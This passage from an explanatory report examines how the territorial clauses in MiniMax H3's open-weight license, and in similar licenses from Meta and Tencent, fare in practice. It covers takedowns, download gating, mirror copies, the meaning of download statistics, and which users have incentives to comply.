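Takedowns are also a poor way to enforce a territorial clause. Removing a modified version of H3 from Hugging Face takes it away from developers in Japan and Brazil, who are allowed to use it, as well as from Americans, while MiniMax's own copy stays on the same site for anyone to download. A takedown notice makes more sense against an upload that omits the license text or mislabels H3 as Apache 2.0.

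Hosts can also remove a model without a copyright complaint. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes a case in which a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing. He said that making models for political purposes violated the terms of the software behind the model. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. A host could choose to enforce a territorial clause in the same informal way, for example by blocking visitors from the excluded countries.

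American law has a separate rule against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. MiniMax can't use it, because H3's download page has no lock. Meta could try to use it against someone who evaded the block on EU visitors to its Llama 3.2 pages, but Meta would need to show that the weights are a copyrighted work and that a location check counts as a lock under the statute.

### The enforcement record

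Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no AI developer had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even where misuse was obvious. No developer is known to have sued over a territorial clause either. Some enforcement may have happened privately, since a company that receives a lawyer's letter and deletes a model has little reason to announce it.

Developers have occasionally acted against copies of their weights for other reasons. Hugging Face's public archive, *takedown-notices*, lists a complaint from Stability AI on 20 October 2022, when the startup Runway published version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property but soon withdrew the complaint, which was about who had the right to publish the model. More recently, a project called Heretic removed its modified Llama models after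 a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*, which doesn't connect the notice to the EU exclusion.

Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers avoid these cases partly because they could lose more than they gain. Many AI companies train on material from websites whose terms prohibit it. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly, the owners of those websites could use the ruling against it. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) highlights their charge that companies are hypocritical when they defend training on public data but try to stop others from doing the same. MiniMax has a particular reason for caution because it would be asking a judge to protect H3 while studios accuse it of building its models from their films.

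A licensor's defeat would also be public. A cautious company in Munich now has to assume that the H3 license might be enforceable. If a German court ruled that nobody owns the weights, the company could stop worrying about the license, and users of other developers' models could stop worrying about theirs.

Under current law, a developer risks little by keeping a territorial clause that it may never be able to enforce. Some legal scholars want to deter companies from writing doubtful terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

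## Do territorial clauses stop people from downloading and using the weights?

Territorial clauses don't stop people from downloading weights, and MiniMax did not restrict access to H3 by technical means. The clause matters mostly to organizations that have to answer to clients, investors or the public. Nvidia reportedly has a license for its H3 project, though a company of its size would have needed one for commercial use anyway. Private users can ignore the clause with little risk, and nobody knows how many do.

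### Controls on the official page

A developer who publishes weights on Hugging Face can gate them by requiring users to request access. Hugging Face's documentation says models are not gated by default, so the developer has to turn this on. For gated datasets, which work in much the same way, Hugging Face tells users to log in, open the page in a browser and agree to share their username and email address. The developer can add further questions.

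With automatic approval, anyone who shares these details gets the files immediately. This keeps nobody out, but it gives the developer a list of users and better evidence that they saw the terms. With manual approval, the developer decides on each request, which would take a lot of staff for a model as popular as H3. Hugging Face also offers the location check that Meta used for Llama 3.2, but the documented setting blocks only EU addresses. MiniMax would have needed another way to block users in the United States, Britain and South Korea.

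MiniMax seems to have used none of these controls. In the model card, it gives users a single command for downloading the files. It also says that Diffusers, a popular software library for image and video models, downloads the files it needs automatically. Neither set of instructions includes a login or a request for access.

The blogger Willison (2026) used a similar command on 4 August, two days after the release. He downloaded about 115 gigabytes of files and made a clip on his laptop in just under 45 minutes. He mentions no approval step either.

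MiniMax's application form for excluded users is separate from the download. Someone in Ohio can download H3 first and apply later, or never apply.

### Reports that users could not download H3

On 4 August, the Chinese trade site CBINEWS wrote that some users could no longer download H3 normally. But a commenter in the license discussion that MiniMax had opened on Hugging Face wrote that "nothing actually stops users in the sanctioned countries from downloading it".

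The commenter was almost certainly right. CBINEWS doesn't quote an affected user, describe an error message or explain how a block worked. It ends by telling readers that people who download H3 are responsible for their own compliance, which suggests that readers can download it.

The complaints on Hugging Face also suggest that the restriction is legal rather than technical. A developer objected that people in the four territories were "legally excluded" from downloading and running the model, but didn't report a failed download. Nobody seems to have posted a block notice for H3 like the one EU visitors saw for Llama 3.2.

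Willison doesn't say where he was, so his download alone doesn't rule out a location check. But together with the model card and the complaints, it leaves little reason to think there was one.

Some downloads may still have failed because the files were large and Hugging Face was busy. The Chinese news site TMTPost reported that MiniMax H3 was the most popular model there by 5 August, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CBINEWS may also have heard that Americans "couldn't" use the model and taken this to mean the files were unavailable.

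### Copies on other pages and other sites

Strict access controls on MiniMax's own page would have covered only one of many sources of the weights. Comfy published a repackaged copy for ComfyUI users, and by 13 August, less than two weeks after MiniMax released H3, the monthly counter on Comfy's page for the model showed 10,365,210 downloads.

Others then duplicated Comfy's copy. A user called cusiman copied the whole 385-gigabyte MiniMax-H3 repository. A OneThing AI server holds another version of Comfy's MiniMax-H3 files, which came from ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, and was last synchronized on 30 August. ModelScope had supported H3 since the day of its release, according to 财经网's *MiniMax H3正式开源，华为昇腾、AMD、HuggingFace、ComfyUI等芯片厂商、开发社区Day 0适配* (2026). So even if Hugging Face deleted every copy it hosts, people could still get the files from China.

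A copy of H3's weights may have appeared before the official release. In *Nice way to get attention*, posted on the page of an uploader called DeepBeepMeep, Aidroch remarked that the weights had appeared there first. That is one user's comment, but early copies are plausible, since many companies had H3 working on their own systems on the day MiniMax published it.

The Llama models show that requiring approval to download weights does little once ungated copies exist. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user complained about a long wait for access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, and another user suggested looking for an ungated copy, such as the ones uploaded by Unsloth. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone whom Meta had approved on its own website but not on Hugging Face got similar advice.

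These users wanted the model without waiting for Meta, and may not have been trying to evade a territorial clause. But a developer in Madrid could follow the same advice to get a vision model if someone has posted an ungated copy.

H3's license requires anyone who reposts the model to pass on MiniMax's terms, but doesn't appear to require them to put the same login or location checks on their own pages. MiniMax could have included that requirement.

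### How often the license stays with the model

Some people who modified H3 told users about the territorial limits. PipeNetwork includes the full agreement with *MiniMax-H3-MLX-8bit*, the compressed version for Apple computers that Willison ran, and warns that the grant is "territorially limited". Its summary doesn't name the four territories, so a user in Seoul would have to open the agreement to find out whether the limits apply there. For another compressed version, *MiniMax-H3-Base*, appautomaton tells users to read the license because it has territorial limits.

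Other copies include less information about the license. Cusiman's duplicate names the license in a tag but has no license file. The person who uploaded *MiniMax H3 ref2va + VBVR subset*, a set of six files from four other accounts, deliberately left out a license, saying the original pages "declare no licence". That seems to be wrong for the two files from Comfy, whose page names H3's license, unless Comfy added the name later.

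The uploader wanted a smaller download for a cloud service, and tells users to check the original pages before any commercial use. But a user who doesn't follow those links won't learn that H3 has excluded territories, even if everyone in the chain acted in good faith.

Two large studies suggest that this is common. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licenses across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects, and compared each model's terms with the license of the software that used it. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive license.

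*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licenses tended to become more permissive from models to their derivatives, often in violation of the original terms.

The 35.5% figure may overstate the problem, because an automated comparison could count a restriction as lost when a developer puts only their own code under a permissive license and leaves the weights under the original one. PipeNetwork, for example, uses Apache 2.0 for its code and MiniMax's license for the weights, and explains the difference clearly.

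Neither study measured whether people obey territorial clauses. Whether a developer copies a license doesn't show whether they obey it. For example, a French developer can copy the H3 license word for word and still run the model in Lyon without permission. The studies do show that many users never see the original terms, so they may not know there are territorial restrictions to follow.

### What the download figures count

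At a partner event on 6 December, MiniMax said that H3 had reached 205 million downloads and 1,893 derived repositories in four months, and that more than 100 universities and laboratories worldwide were using it, as reported in 鞭牛士's *MiniMax闫俊杰：H3累计下载量破2亿次，近30天约26次/秒* (2026). A little over three weeks after its release, H3 had more than 24 million downloads and 300 public derivatives, according to 江.

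Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder and chief executive, said that downloads had grown especially fast in the previous two months. They averaged about 26 per second over the last 30 days, or about 2.2 million a day. The month's total of about 67 million was roughly a third of all downloads. In the first three weeks, the average was closer to 1 million a day.

The number of people who have H3 is certainly far smaller than 205 million. A complete set of compressed files is about 41 gigabytes. If each of the 2.2 million daily downloads had been a full set, Hugging Face and other sites would have had to send about 90 million gigabytes a day for this one model.

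The explanation is how Hugging Face counts downloads. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in each repository. For models that use Diffusers, as H3 does, these include a small index file. Requests for information about one of these files also count, even though they don't transfer it. Programs make such requests to check whether a saved copy is up to date.

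This can make the total too high or too low:

- A cloud service may copy the model onto every machine it starts. The uploader of the six-file set says that RunPod's service works this way. A company that starts 50 machines could therefore add 50 downloads.
- A ComfyUI user needs at least four files: the video model, the text encoder and separate decoders for picture and sound. If Hugging Face counts each of them for Comfy's copy, one installation adds four downloads.
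- Willison's download from the official page may not have counted at all. He fetched one folder without the main index file, which Hugging Face used for counting under the rules it published in 2024.
- Hugging Face doesn't count copies that people pass on by hard drive or download from an unrelated site.

Hugging Face acknowledges in *Publisher Analytics* that these figures include repeat downloads by the same user. It also sometimes revises them. In June 2026, a developer reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the all-time total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fallen from 6.7 million to 6.0 million in five days. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue.

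鞭牛士 also doesn't report which pages MiniMax's total covers. Comfy's copy alone had more than 10 million downloads by mid-August, so including other people's copies would make a big difference. The figure for derived repositories is imprecise too, since it could include compressed versions, small add-ons and plain duplicates as well as models that someone trained further.

The public counter also doesn't record where people are. Hugging Face sells an extra on its Enterprise Plus plan that provides logs with the country of each request and an anonymized code for the user or IP address. MiniMax could use these logs to estimate how many downloads from its own page came from the excluded territories, but it hasn't published that breakdown.

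Even those logs would show where the computer is, not where the person using it is. Someone in Korea who downloads H3 to a rented server in Tokyo would appear to be in Japan. MiniMax also wouldn't get logs for Comfy's page, because Hugging Face gives organizations logs only for their own repositories.

The figures show that H3 spread quickly despite the clause, but not how quickly it would have spread without it. They also don't show how much H3 was used in the four territories. If a tenth of the requests came from the United States, that would be 20 million requests, but a few thousand busy servers might have made them.

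### American projects built on H3

Several American organizations have worked on H3 in public. This doesn't show they broke the license, because MiniMax can give permission without either side announcing it.

| Organization | Work on H3 | Reported permission |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, with MIT researchers | Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, which produces sharper 2K and 4K video | Licensed, according to 江 |
| Pika, an AI video company | Pika H3 Flex, which needs fewer steps to make a clip and gives professional users more control | Not stated |
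| Comfy | Lower memory use, so that H3 runs on more consumer graphics cards | Official reseller of licenses since late August; its own terms are not public |
| FastVideo, a project started at the University of California San Diego | Faster generation and support for more hardware | Not stated |

江 writes that "Nvidia and other" related projects involve authorization from MiniMax, and the article's headline mentions a Silicon Valley company that came to discuss a license. 江 hints at Pika, the only other company in the article that fits, but doesn't say that it has a license.

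Comfy almost certainly has an agreement with MiniMax, since it sells licenses on MiniMax's behalf. That agreement may be older than the reselling arrangement. 财经网 lists ComfyUI among the platforms that were ready for H3 on 3 August, along with the American chipmakers AMD and Intel. They probably needed the files in advance to be ready that day, and MiniMax was the obvious supplier. MiniMax's community projects page also features a quotation praising Comfy as the place "where video models come alive".

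It is less clear whether FastVideo had a license. Its researchers used distillation and a method that skips some of the model's calculations. 江 praises this work for making H3 easier to run but doesn't mention a license. If approval is as automatic as Ryan Lee said, the group could have got one through MiniMax's form within minutes.

Nvidia's license is the best evidence that a large company won't rely on freely downloadable files alone, but it is weak evidence that the territorial clause was why Nvidia got the license. Nvidia earns far more than $20 million a year, so it would have needed MiniMax's authorization to use H3 commercially even if it were based in Tokyo.

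江 also gives reasons for buying a license that are unrelated to territory. Large companies may want customized models, technical support, deployment help and a reliable long-term relationship with the developer. A better test of the territorial exclusion would be an American company with revenue below $20 million that got a license only because of its location. Pika might qualify, but neither its revenue nor any license appears in the reporting on H3.

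### European use of Llama and Hunyuan

Llama's vision models and Tencent's Hunyuan models have been available for longer, so Europeans have had more time to use them without permission, and some probably have. But the public evidence is mainly people discussing whether they could, and nobody seems to have measured actual use.

In *Can Llama3.2 Vision be used by researchers in europe?*, a Reddit discussion, one commenter thought Meta probably wouldn't sue a European who published research on the model, although its terms prohibited this. Another, Jamais_Vu206, was certain Meta would leave individuals alone because legal action would only bring bad publicity. Jamais_Vu206 also thought professional use was "probably not sustainable" and that a European company couldn't build a hosting business on the model.

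Others looked for a way to comply. One suggested using OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, reasoning that this would make a European an end user, whom Meta's clause doesn't exclude. The same person acknowledged that this wouldn't help anyone who wanted to train the model further.

None of these commenters said they were using the model in Europe. Their comments are evidence of what people expected Meta to do. Those expectations matched what later happened, since Meta isn't known to have sued anyone over the clause.

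The Hunyuan evidence suggests that a territorial clause can worry even private users. Arunderan found the model already available in ComfyUI but asked whether to avoid it completely, and was most concerned by the ban on using it outside the Territory. If the rumor that a video maker took down a Hunyuan clip is true, at least one person removed published work because of the clause, without any action by Tencent.

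Forum posts probably make people look more compliant than they are, because the people who ask about the license in public are the ones who care about it. Others just download the model, and anyone who knowingly breaks a license has good reason not to write about it.

### Who has reason to comply

The Hugging Face commenter who said that nothing prevented downloads also predicted that "only companies will comply not to risk it". This is broadly plausible, because outsiders usually check what a company does. An advertising client may want a written promise that the agency had the right to use everything in a campaign. Investors' lawyers often review a startup's software licenses before a deal, and an insurer may ask about licenses before covering a film.

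An investor who finds an unlicensed model at the center of a product can ask for a lower price or tell the company to replace the model, even without believing that MiniMax would win in court. For a startup in Paris, that may be a greater risk than a lawsuit. The problem can also come up years later, when the founders want to sell the company and replacing the model has become expensive.

If the form works as Lee described, getting permission is easy by comparison, so a company might spend ten minutes applying even if it thinks a lawsuit is unlikely. A larger company may also care about its relationship with MiniMax, particularly if it wants early access to the next model.

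Companies that sell hosted access to H3 have even more reason to comply. They advertise the models they offer, so MiniMax can find them with a search, and they need good relations with developers. The cloud service fal, for example, supported H3 on its first day. Such companies are more likely to make a deal with MiniMax than to stop offering the model.

Hugging Face, which only stores the files, has kept many copies of H3 online, including some that don't include the license. It has little reason to check each copy's territorial terms when MiniMax itself has posted the same files there without restricting access.

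Universities have mixed incentives. Researchers usually name the models they use in their papers, so a violation would be easy to discover, and a university's lawyers may object. But a lab that publishes useful work on H3 helps MiniMax, which says more than 100 universities and laboratories are among its users. MiniMax doesn't say how many of them are in the excluded territories or how many have licenses. FastVideo is an example of an American university group working openly on H3, but it doesn't show whether the group asked for permission first.

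Private users have the least reason to comply. No client or investor asks which model they used, and a lawsuit over a few clips would cost MiniMax more than it could recover. Compliance is also hardest for them, because they have to fill out a form that asks for a company name.

Freelancers and very small studios are harder to predict. A video editor in Berlin probably has no lawyer, and her clients may never ask which model she used. She might pay for Comfy's license, use the API or quietly run the downloaded files. Her choice may depend on her clients, because a large broadcaster is much more likely to ask about licenses than a local restaurant.
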